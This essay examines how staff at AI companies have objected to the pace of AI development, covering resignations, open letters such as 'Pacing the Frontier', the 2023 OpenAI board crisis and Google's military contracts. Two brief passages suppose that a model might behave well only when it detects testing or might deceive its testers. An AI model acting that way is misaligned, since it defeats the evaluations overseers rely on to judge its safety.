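Technology workers have objected to their employers' main products before. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, searched American newspapers for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft up to March 2025 and found 153. The most common were anonymous leaks to the media and passive internal protests such as petitions, with 33 each, followed by lawsuits, with 25. Resignations and public protests became more common after 2015.

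Of the actions, 43 were over pay, benefits and employment status, 24 over diversity and discrimination, 22 over war and the treatment of Palestinians, and 15 over sexual harassment. Fear of the technology itself was not among the leading causes. The count relies on newspaper reports, so it misses most of the objections that stayed inside the companies.

Abdalla also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions to compare 37 tactics, though only five people completed all the comparisons. Respondents generally thought riskier tactics achieved more (correlation 0.58). They rated quitting as risky and put it in the lower half for impact, but they thought quitting in protest was much more effective than quitting quietly and only slightly riskier. They thought highly of leaks, strikes and disruptive protests at work. Organizing colleagues and working with outside activists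 ranked second for overall impact but only about halfway down for quick results, which could be a problem for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

These are a few activists' opinions about what works. They are useful mainly as evidence of what activists feel able to do, and colleagues who have never protested may feel able to do much less.

Building a competing product stood out as an effective and fairly safe tactic. Abdalla argues that if every company behaves the same way, protest at all of them may change little, whereas a more ethical competitor can take business from them. This tactic is difficult to use when the complaint is about the pace of development, because a new company adds another competitor to the race, as happened when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

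According to Abdalla, workers' protests have succeeded less often since Google dropped Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and let a military contract called Project Maven lapse. Companies have retaliated more, and have written contracts that stop them from cancelling a project because of pressure from workers. An AI company could similarly promise a customer its next model by a fixed date, which would make it more expensive to accept later objections from staff.

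Abdalla's remedy is a radical flank, a faction with larger demands and more disruptive tactics that makes the moderates look reasonable. At an AI company, this might be a group that refuses to work on more capable models. Executives might then be more willing to negotiate with colleagues who want only a month's delay for extra tests.

The evidence on radical flanks is mixed. Some of the research Abdalla cites found that they increase support for moderates, while a study of violent flanks found that these led to more repression but did not necessarily hold back the cause. Abdalla does not rule out violence, which the activists rated highest for both risk and impact, but notes that a radical flank need not be violent. A radical flank that goes too far can also discredit the whole movement. Violence would be especially damaging to people who object that AI companies put lives at risk.

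A radical demand may also fail to make a moderate one look better. Executives who believe any delay helps a more reckless rival may see a month's delay as the first step towards a shutdown and resist it for that reason.

### How AI researchers differ

Some of these findings may understate how much power AI researchers have. A restaurant can replace a waiter quickly, but only a few people can run certain AI research projects, so a company has more reason to keep them. They are also well known, and Coxon's resignation post had a huge audience that a garment worker who quits would not have.

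Being one of a few also has a disadvantage, because a promise of anonymity is worth less in a small group. At Shahi Exports, 916 workers were invited to the survey, so a supervisor would have struggled to guess who had said what. If an AI company surveys a safety team of six and one answer mentions a specific flaw in a test, everyone may know who wrote it.

High pay could make researchers bolder, because they can afford to be out of work, or more cautious, because they have more to lose. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, in the newsletter someselectedstories, summarizes a survey of 439 full-time employees which found that silence did not vary with income or education. This is evidence against assuming that well-paid experts speak freely, but the survey probably included few people paid nearly as much as a leading AI researcher.

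The biggest difference is that the dispute about AI concerns a forecast. Garment workers know what they earn, and a restaurant manager can try a new rota for a month. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at 10%, while the chief executive puts it at 1%. Ten safe years would hardly show who was right, because the researcher thought that outcome 90% likely and the chief executive 99%. If AI did kill everyone, nobody would be left to settle the dispute.

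A researcher can therefore follow all the usual advice, taking a clear and polite argument to the right person, and still lack the solid data that people think an objection needs. It may help to add a prediction that managers can check sooner, for instance that the next model will behave well only when it can tell it is being tested. An experiment could settle that within months, although the managers might accept the result and still disagree about whether to stop.

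## Who has left over the pace of development, and why have others stayed?

Since 2020, well-known researchers have left OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with warnings about safety. Only two of the eight departures in the table were mainly about the pace of development, though the press tends to list them all together. In most of the other six, people had stopped trusting the company's leaders or its priorities.

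| Who left | When | Role | Was pace the reason? | What the employer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | From late 2020 | OpenAI's vice president of research, with other staff | Absent | Kept building larger models and released ChatGPT in 2022 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 | Senior researcher, Google | One of several | Restated its commitment to responsible AI and launched its Gemini models that December |
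| William Saunders | February 2024 | Alignment researcher, OpenAI | One of several | Nothing in public at the time |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Governance researcher, OpenAI | One of several | Dropped the non-disparagement terms he had refused to sign, after press coverage |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team | One of several | Disbanded the team and set up a safety committee |
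| Steven Adler | November 2024, announced January 2025 | Safety researcher, OpenAI | Main | Brought some releases forward to answer a Chinese rival |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Leader of a safeguards research team, Anthropic | One of several, at most | Dropped a pledge to halt development, the same month |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | Main | The chief executive said he mostly agreed, but had ruled out a halt |

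### From Anthropic's founders to Mrinank Sharma

Anthropic's founders are an awkward first example of people leaving over the pace of development, because they left OpenAI to build the same technology. Dario Amodei explained the departure about four years later in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said the group had found that models kept improving with more computing power and data, and had concluded that anyone building something so important had to take great care over it. "We didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously," he said, but he did not complain that OpenAI was going too fast.

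Amodei did describe one later decision about pace, when Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. He believes the delay had real commercial consequences. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway and the race began, so leaving OpenAI had given Amodei control of one company's timing but not of the industry's. When the split came up again in June 2026, he talked like a competitor. Business Today (2026) quoted him as saying, "We'll see who wins in the market."

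Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google at 75. Lichtenberg recounts that Hinton no longer believed general AI was decades away and wanted to speak freely about the risks. Hinton said Google had "acted very responsibly". He also told Reuters that pausing research, as an open letter had just proposed, was "utterly unrealistic". The speed of progress alarmed him, but Google had not refused any request from him to slow down.

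Three people who worked on the long-term risks of AI left OpenAI in the first half of 2024. Saunders resigned in February and said little about it until May. That summer he compared OpenAI to the builders of the Titanic, who promoted their ship as safe but gave it too few lifeboats. He said he didn't want to work for "the Titanic of AI", and complained that the company put new products ahead of preparing for what those products might lead to.

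Kokotajlo tried voice before he left. He told The New York Times that he had urged OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety" by putting more effort into guarding against the risks and less into making models smarter. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman agreed but little changed. In April he wrote to colleagues that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, adding, "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready." He thought the company was rushing forward regardless. Of the three, he came closest to resigning over pace, although he put the loss of confidence first.

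Leike had also argued with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. The company set up his team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. When he left, Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Within days OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its members around the company. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

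Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Leike and resigned the same week. Lichtenberg counts this among the safety departures, and disputes about safety preceded it. But Sutskever's farewell message expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI safely. He may have been more worried than he admitted, but what he wrote doesn't establish that.

Adler's departure was more clearly about pace. He left OpenAI in November 2024 after four years and announced it in January 2025, saying he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He described a trap in which even a company that wanted to be careful had to speed up, because others could cut corners to catch up with it. In one example from that same week, Altman responded to a strong, cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by saying OpenAI would bring some of its own releases forward.

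Sharma's resignation from Anthropic is harder to classify. He warned that "the world is in peril" from AI and several other connected crises. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was for him and the organization to let values govern their actions, and that he hoped to study poetry. He thought human wisdom had to keep up with human power, which is a kind of worry about pace, but he did not ask Anthropic to slow down.

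Other resignations in the same news stories were over different issues. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, left the next month over an agreement with the Pentagon, citing surveillance and autonomous weapons. Someone could share either objection and still want more capable models as soon as possible, so these cases are no evidence of how many staff want a pause.

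### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had already left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026, and considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives': AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026). That move resembles the exit of Hirschman's customers, who switch to a better supplier. When he resigned from Anthropic about four months later, he had no third company to move to.

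He had spent three years helping to make models more capable through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. On the evening of September 8, he published seven posts on X. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused his two employers of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself.

He criticized the two companies for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. It is unclear which is worse, since OpenAI's staff might slow down if someone convinced them of the danger, while Anthropic's were already convinced and carrying on.

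The Next Web pointed out that Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of faking its safety work, and he had told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep up with rivals. According to The Korea Times, his charge of irresponsibility rests on his view that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments intervene or developers slow down together. By that standard, Anthropic would be acting irresponsibly even if it carried out every test perfectly. People who reject the standard can accept everything Coxon reported about the company and still think it is behaving well.

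In one of the posts that Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduced, he also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". He wrote that a private company shouldn't launch the final stage of AI development, and that the world might need costly measures such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

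He ended by asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan described this as a call to follow his lead, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) described it as a call to rethink their work. His wording was broader, since a researcher could call for different conditions without resigning.

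Critics questioned Coxon's motives and experience. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reported that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. The blogger thought this looked like an ordinary press embargo. Some critics also claimed that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only six weeks. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, called such claims lies that may have come from an inaccurate AI-generated profile, even though he thinks fears of extinction by 2030 are absurd. Money is an unlikely motive, since Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares and told Mills that he still owned a stake in OpenAI that would probably lose value if governments took his advice.

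Anthropic's first official response, a statement to CBS, praised the company's own safeguards. Five days after the resignation, according to the blogger paddo, Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. In an essay published the day before, Amodei had argued for pacing AI development but specified that this did not mean halting training. Paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was a quick verdict, published on the day of the interview, but there was a precedent for a chief executive accepting much of the criticism from an employee who had resigned. In 2024 Altman replied to Leike's resignation by saying that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do.

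### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger gave the 10% figure that made the headlines. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The 10% estimate was his own, but a summary box on The Korea Times' story attributed it to Anthropic, where he is a senior employee.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from Anthropic more shocking than the resignation. Readers who share his reaction will want to know why Hubinger still works there.

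Marks said he does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will reduce the chance of extinction. His post was otherwise about as bleak as Coxon's. He wrote that developers can nudge their models towards better behaviour but have no robust way to align them. The plan, "insofar as there is a plan", is for AI models to become good enough at alignment to do a better job on their successors. He also wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down".

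Coxon and Marks therefore agree about the danger, why companies carry on and, broadly, the need to slow down, but they differ over what one person should do about it. Their jobs may explain some of that difference, since Coxon made models more capable and Marks studies how to keep them under control.

### Does safety work need people inside?

After Coxon's resignation, Chat GPT Is Eating the World asked whether everyone would have been better off if he had stayed to help Anthropic with its safety problems. This is the most common argument for staying. The newest models exist only inside the companies, and to find out whether one of them deceives its testers, a researcher needs to run it and ideally see how it was made.

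Leike's career partly supports the argument. He left OpenAI and within weeks was working on alignment at Anthropic, so he exchanged access to one company's models for access to another's. But he could do that only because he thought Anthropic was safer, whereas Coxon had tried Anthropic and given up on it.

Others who left did work that doesn't require inside access. Kokotajlo started a forecasting group and in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a race to automate AI research ends badly. Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee. Both drew on what they had seen at OpenAI.

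Access to a company's models isn't enough on its own either. Leike's team had OpenAI's models, the backing of its chief scientist and a public promise of computing power, but still ran short of computing power. Anthropic's record looks better. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that for about four years the company paid for a team to study the inner workings of its models, although the work had no commercial value and competition was fierce. The team published its results for others to use. A safety researcher deciding whether to stay could ask which team theirs resembles, and in particular whether it gets the computing power it was promised.

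The argument for staying is much weaker for people like Coxon. He could have moved to a safety team, but a researcher who stays in pretraining mostly helps make models more capable.

### Who gains when a worried researcher leaves?

Staff who stay often fear that leaving would benefit someone less careful, either their replacement or a rival company.

Events at OpenAI in 2024 give some support to the fear about replacements. The company broke up its superintelligence team when the team's leaders left. The members' work continued elsewhere in the company, but nobody took over arguing for the team's share of computing power. If Leike had stayed, the team might have survived. But he thought he had reached a breaking point because arguing wasn't working, so it might have remained a small group that never got what it needed.

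Some of the rivals that AI developers fear were founded by people who distrusted an existing developer. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to develop advanced AI alone. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they didn't trust it, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence a month after he left. Each group could sincerely believe that it would be more careful than the people it had left. There are now four developers where there might have been one, and each can point to the other three as a reason to hurry.

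Amodei would reply that a careful competitor improves the others. Anthropic published the first safety framework, he said, and other leading companies followed within months. The founders achieved this by leaving OpenAI, and it is hard to see how they could have done it by arguing inside the company. But this influence depends on Anthropic staying careful, so its February 2026 decision to drop its pledge mattered to people beyond its own staff. Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone.

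The case for leaving starts with the fact that people who help build more capable models speed up the race, whatever they think of it. Hinton told The New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't.

The excuse that one resignation makes little difference is roughly accurate for most individuals. Suppose a pretraining team has 50 equally productive members, one resigns, and the company takes six months to find an equal replacement. The team loses 1% of a year's work, or a little under four days. Coxon can't have slowed Anthropic down much by withdrawing his labour. If his resignation had a large effect, it was through what he published. But since his absence would hardly have hurt the company, he also couldn't have justified staying by saying that a less careful rival would gain if he left.

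Safety researchers can speed up the race too. Leike and others at OpenAI helped develop ways of training models on human feedback, partly as a method of alignment. The same methods made ChatGPT pleasant enough to use that millions of people wanted it. Making models more obedient also makes them easier to sell, so whether the work is worthwhile depends on how much of the safety problem it solves. Judging by Marks's own account of the state of alignment, much of that problem remains unsolved.

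### Does their presence reassure outsiders?

The other main argument for leaving is that worried staff give the company credibility by staying. Outsiders may assume the danger can't be so bad if the people who understand it best are willing to work there.

There is some evidence that companies use safety work to win trust. When the host at the Council on Foreign Relations said that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing, Amodei first cited the team that studies the inner workings of its models. This was a fair answer because the company had paid for the work. But the team's members were helping to persuade an influential audience that the company could be trusted, whether or not they agreed.

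By contrast, Hubinger's and Marks's jobs made their warnings more alarming, because they had recent knowledge and no obvious reason to make their employer look dangerous. The blogger paddo argued that a resignation, otherwise one person's claim, becomes a disclosure when the head of alignment confirms it and gives a number. Paddo also counts OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who confirmed the account, but Pachocki's call for "extreme caution" came two days before Coxon's posts. After those posts, two members of OpenAI's safety staff did write, in a personal capacity, that they thought the companies should slow down.

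So the objection applies mainly to people who stay and keep their fears to themselves, or who sound more cheerful in public than they feel. A safety researcher who discusses alignment techniques on a podcast for two hours without mentioning that they think the whole race is reckless gives listeners the wrong idea. The researcher may have a good reason. Large companies generally let employees talk to the media only if they trust them not to cause embarrassing headlines, and someone who loses that permission can't inform the public about anything. But staying quiet to keep that permission is a version of Thomson's effectiveness trap.

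Coxon needed colleagues inside to back him up. They also depended on his resignation, because without it Hubinger and Marks would have had no occasion to say so much at once to so many people.

Some people stay simply because they disagree with the objectors. Staff at OpenAI who take the risk of extinction seriously have written that they oppose a pause. They argue that it would deny people the benefits of AI, and that computing power would build up in the meantime, so capability might jump suddenly when the pause ended. Others stay even though they would like a worldwide halt, because they think their own resignation would be useless unless many people at rival companies left too.

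### What public resignations leave out

We can't infer how common any of these views is from the number of public resignations. That number includes only people who left and publicly explained why, and most people who object may do neither.

The same number of public resignations over the pace of development can come from very different numbers of objectors. In a hypothetical company of 4,000 employees, two people would resign publicly over pace in a year if 200 staff (5%) objected, 10% of the objectors left and 10% of those leavers publicly explained why. Two would also do so if 2,000 staff (50%) objected, but only 2% of the objectors left and 5% of those leavers publicly explained why.

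Even the people who did speak publicly didn't do so right away. Saunders said nothing in public for about three months and Adler for two. Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears before he resigned, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI. On September 7 an outsider would have had no reason to doubt that he was a willing member of the race. Some former employees have also signed agreements not to criticize the company, and others want to keep their friends and get another job in the industry.

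Statements by people who stay have the same weakness. Paddo, following the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, attributes the replies to Coxon to a preference cascade, in which people reveal an opinion they had been hiding once they see that others share it. If that is right, there was a lot of hidden agreement, and there may be more. But Lichtenberg warns that cascades can also make agreement look far more common than it is, as people repeat what everyone around them seems to believe. It is hard to tell which of these happened from a handful of posts on X.

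Marcus concludes that Coxon, after three years at the two companies, can testify that this way of thinking is common there, but presumably not that it is universal. That seems about right. Marks's impression that senior staff are more worried than junior staff deserves similar caution, because people who lead safety teams probably hear more about other people's fears than most of their colleagues do.

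Better evidence would require an anonymous survey of everyone at a company and everyone who had left it in the past year. The survey would need separate questions about danger and pausing, because someone can fear the technology and still think a pause is unrealistic, as Hinton did in 2023.

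## What have open letters and collective threats to leave achieved?

Six weeks before Jacob Coxon resigned, he and Evan Hubinger signed an open letter with more than 1,100 other employees of AI companies. Signing with colleagues is much safer than resigning alone, and it lets outsiders count the people who hold a view. But signatories don't usually commit to doing anything if the letter is ignored, whereas staff who jointly threaten to leave commit to resigning if their demand isn't met. At OpenAI, such a threat reversed a decision within days, although the decision had nothing to do with a pause.

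### Five letters

| Letter | What the signers wanted | Signatures | Staff of AI companies | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | All developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | More than 30,000 | No separate count | No leading company paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | The world to treat extinction from AI as a priority | More than 350 | No separate count, but three chief executives signed | More public discussion of the risk |
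| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | AI companies to let staff criticize them over risks | 13 | 13, including former staff | More attention to protecting whistleblowers |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | More than 50,000 | No separate count | No ban |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | The US government to support tools for pacing | 1,134 on the first day | Practically all | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

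The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, organized the March 2023 letter soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* lists it as "Ignored by labs". Most of the signers didn't work at the companies they wanted to pause, so they couldn't threaten to quit. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

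That May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which was easy to do because it didn't commit them to anything.

Only 13 people signed A Right to Warn, but all were current or former employees of AI companies. Robins-Early, in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*, counted 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The Hill reported that they wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to support "a culture of open criticism". They asked for a safer way to object, which is a smaller demand than slowing AI development, but six of the 13 still withheld their names.

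The superintelligence statement, which had more than 50,000 signers according to the AI Safety Newsletter, was far more radical. It called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. An OpenAI employee who signed would have been asking governments to outlaw something the company was openly trying to make.

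### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that Coxon and Hubinger signed, appeared on July 28, 2026. The signers wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then grow too fast for people to understand or control. They said society might need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and no one has the means to slow everyone down. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ...".

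The signers did not ask any company to slow down now, but some coverage missed this. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development while safety measures caught up.

They also did not specify the tools, though researchers are already working on some candidates. For instance, if a company reports enough detail about a computation, an inspector can in principle rerun part of it and get exactly the same numbers, which would help to show that the company is using its chips as declared.

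The copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The other 18 worked at smaller developers, such as Thinking Machines, or at companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The total had passed 1,200 a day later and reached 1,324 by August 2, when Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence had also signed.

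These companies differ in size, so the AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of people who listed each employer on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprinted the results. By that evening, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed (546 of 5,567), compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's (199 of 10,219).

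The percentages are rough. They include recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers, and Mowshowitz pointed out that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed. The figure for Google probably overstates the share of DeepMind staff who signed, because some of the 199 signatories worked elsewhere in Google, while the staff total of 10,219 is far too small to cover the whole company. The other 90% of Anthropic's staff did not necessarily disagree with the letter, as some may not have seen it yet.

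### A text that almost anyone could sign

The signers disagreed about whether AI development should slow down or stop. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon be urgent. Their colleague Vie McCoy signed but opposed a stop, and promised to fight any attempt to pause forever. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

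Mowshowitz credits three choices by the drafters. They asked for preparation, so people who thought it was too early for a slowdown could still agree. They wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown". They also left the size of the danger vague, so a researcher who fears extinction and one who mainly fears cyberattacks could both sign.

The disadvantage is that nobody can tell from the list how many signers would support using the tools. If a government had the means to pause development next year and proposed to do so, Gao and McCoy might well disagree about it.

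Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, accused the drafters of "softpedaling". They had begun by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but this was not guaranteed. Soares thought engineers would be ridiculed for describing a bridge that way if even the optimists among them gave it a 2% to 20% chance of disaster. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

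Mowshowitz liked Soares's sentence but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signers. McCoy's comments suggest he was right about at least some of them. A blunter letter might have shown the public more of what people like Gao believe, but it would have been weaker evidence that people with very different views all want a way to slow development. Soares was glad the letter existed and called it progress.

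### When the chief executive signs too

Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees and managers at OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore addressing the government together, so the letter was hardly dissent there.

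This made it safer to sign. Just under a quarter of the first day's signers were anonymous, compared with nearly half for A Right to Warn. Paoli (2025) reported in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* that the employees anonymously criticized their company's approach to AI in a letter to its chief executive, Andy Jassy.

But a safe signature is also less informative, because an Anthropic employee whose name appears below Amodei's may not have been willing to sign against his wishes.

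Meta, by contrast, had just backed a rival letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the pacing letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that other developers' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The 62 signatures from Meta may therefore be better evidence that staff are willing to disagree with their employer than the 533 from Anthropic.

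The executives on the list also drew criticism from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." A company can reasonably refuse to halt alone for fear of less careful rivals, but it can do plenty else without waiting for them. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Companies could also support outside audits, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states.

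Other critics suspected that the big companies wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out. O'Callahan (2026), a signer at Google, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that all the signers he knew were sincere. They probably were, but sincere people can still support rules that protect their employer. A better test would be whether the rules shut out small developers. A limit on training runs that use billions of dollars' worth of chips would not affect small developers, but a licence that takes 50 lawyers to obtain would exclude them.

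### Washington's answer

The Trump administration was worried about China. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The economist Christian Catalini had made the same objection to the letter in July, asking why China would wait if American companies paced themselves.

This is a good argument against a halt by American companies alone, but the signers hadn't proposed one. They wanted the means for an international slowdown, in which each country could slow down on the condition that the other did too. If Bessent expects China to cheat, he has a reason to want a reliable way to catch it. The signers couldn't show that China would agree to be inspected, and better tools might not change that.

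Two readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether such letters work. One argued that a staff letter works when it pressures management, and that this one would fail because its goal was to change American foreign policy. The same reader wrote that physicists who built nuclear weapons and then petitioned against them also had little influence. The other, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that policymakers know they can't judge what is important, and that a credible public signal gives them cover to act.

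Bessent's reply supports the first reader. There is a little evidence for the second, since Congressman Ted Lieu tied the letter to a proposed "kill-switch" bill for AI. The signers have also made it harder to claim that only outsiders worry about the speed of AI development.

### The threat that brought back Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI employees largely got what they demanded in a collective letter. On November 17, the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. By November 22, Altman was back and most of the board had gone.

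The staff met almost all the conditions of the game described earlier. Microsoft had said it would hire all of them, so their threat to leave was credible. OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. The board could meet their demand at once, without anyone else's cooperation, and everyone would see whether it had.

Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Business Insider later reported that staff had not wanted to work for Microsoft, but the threat worked because the board couldn't safely assume they were bluffing.

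The episode is a problem for anyone who hopes that mass threats will make AI development safer, because staff can use the same power to remove a restraint on a company as to impose one. OpenAI's founders had given the board power over the company so that it could put its mission ahead of profit. The board didn't say that it had dismissed Altman over safety, but two of the members who lost their seats had links to the AI safety movement.

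A mass threat over a pause would lack most of these advantages. Microsoft offered the staff a chance to continue the same work, and using such an offer would defeat the purpose of people who want that work to stop. Altman's return protected the value of employees' shares, whereas a pause would probably reduce it. Staff who want every developer to slow down are also asking for something their employer can't grant.

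### Google's military contracts, in 2018 and 2026

Google employees have twice organized against military work, with opposite results. In 2018 more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw the company from Project Maven, where it was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

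Google had little to lose by giving way to the protest. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, and the company was competing for researchers who could easily get jobs elsewhere. According to The New York Times, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026 because its staff had made it drop the contract eight years before. By then, Google had already removed the ban on weapons from its principles, in February 2025.

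By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse too. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), they wrote that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous.

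Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's negotiations collapsing. Staff at the two companies now knew each other's positions, but it was their executives who had to trust each other. The signers had not said what they would do if the executives gave in.

Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to supply the missing threat to leave. He thought Google would barely notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that a few people were so hard to replace that Pichai would have to listen to them. One was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean, wrote 25 pages of proposed rules and contract terms, and took them to a lunch with him.

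Turner built the plan around one person because he thought managers could easily break up a larger group. If five senior researchers agreed to resign together, the company could offer each a $15 million bonus to stay. If two accepted, the other three might decide that leaving was now pointless.

Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that he threatened to leave Google. In April, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work. Google still signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Turner resigned.

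Google had much more to lose than in 2018. The Pentagon had just tried to blacklist Anthropic for refusing, and OpenAI had already accepted a deal. Executives considering a pause face similar pressure from the government and rivals.

### Union drives

Some DeepMind staff in London have turned to a more permanent form of organization. In May 2026, those in the Communication Workers Union voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with the union, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that there had been no vote among employees in general. Google turned down the request but offered to negotiate through a state-backed conciliation service, Reuters (2026) reported.

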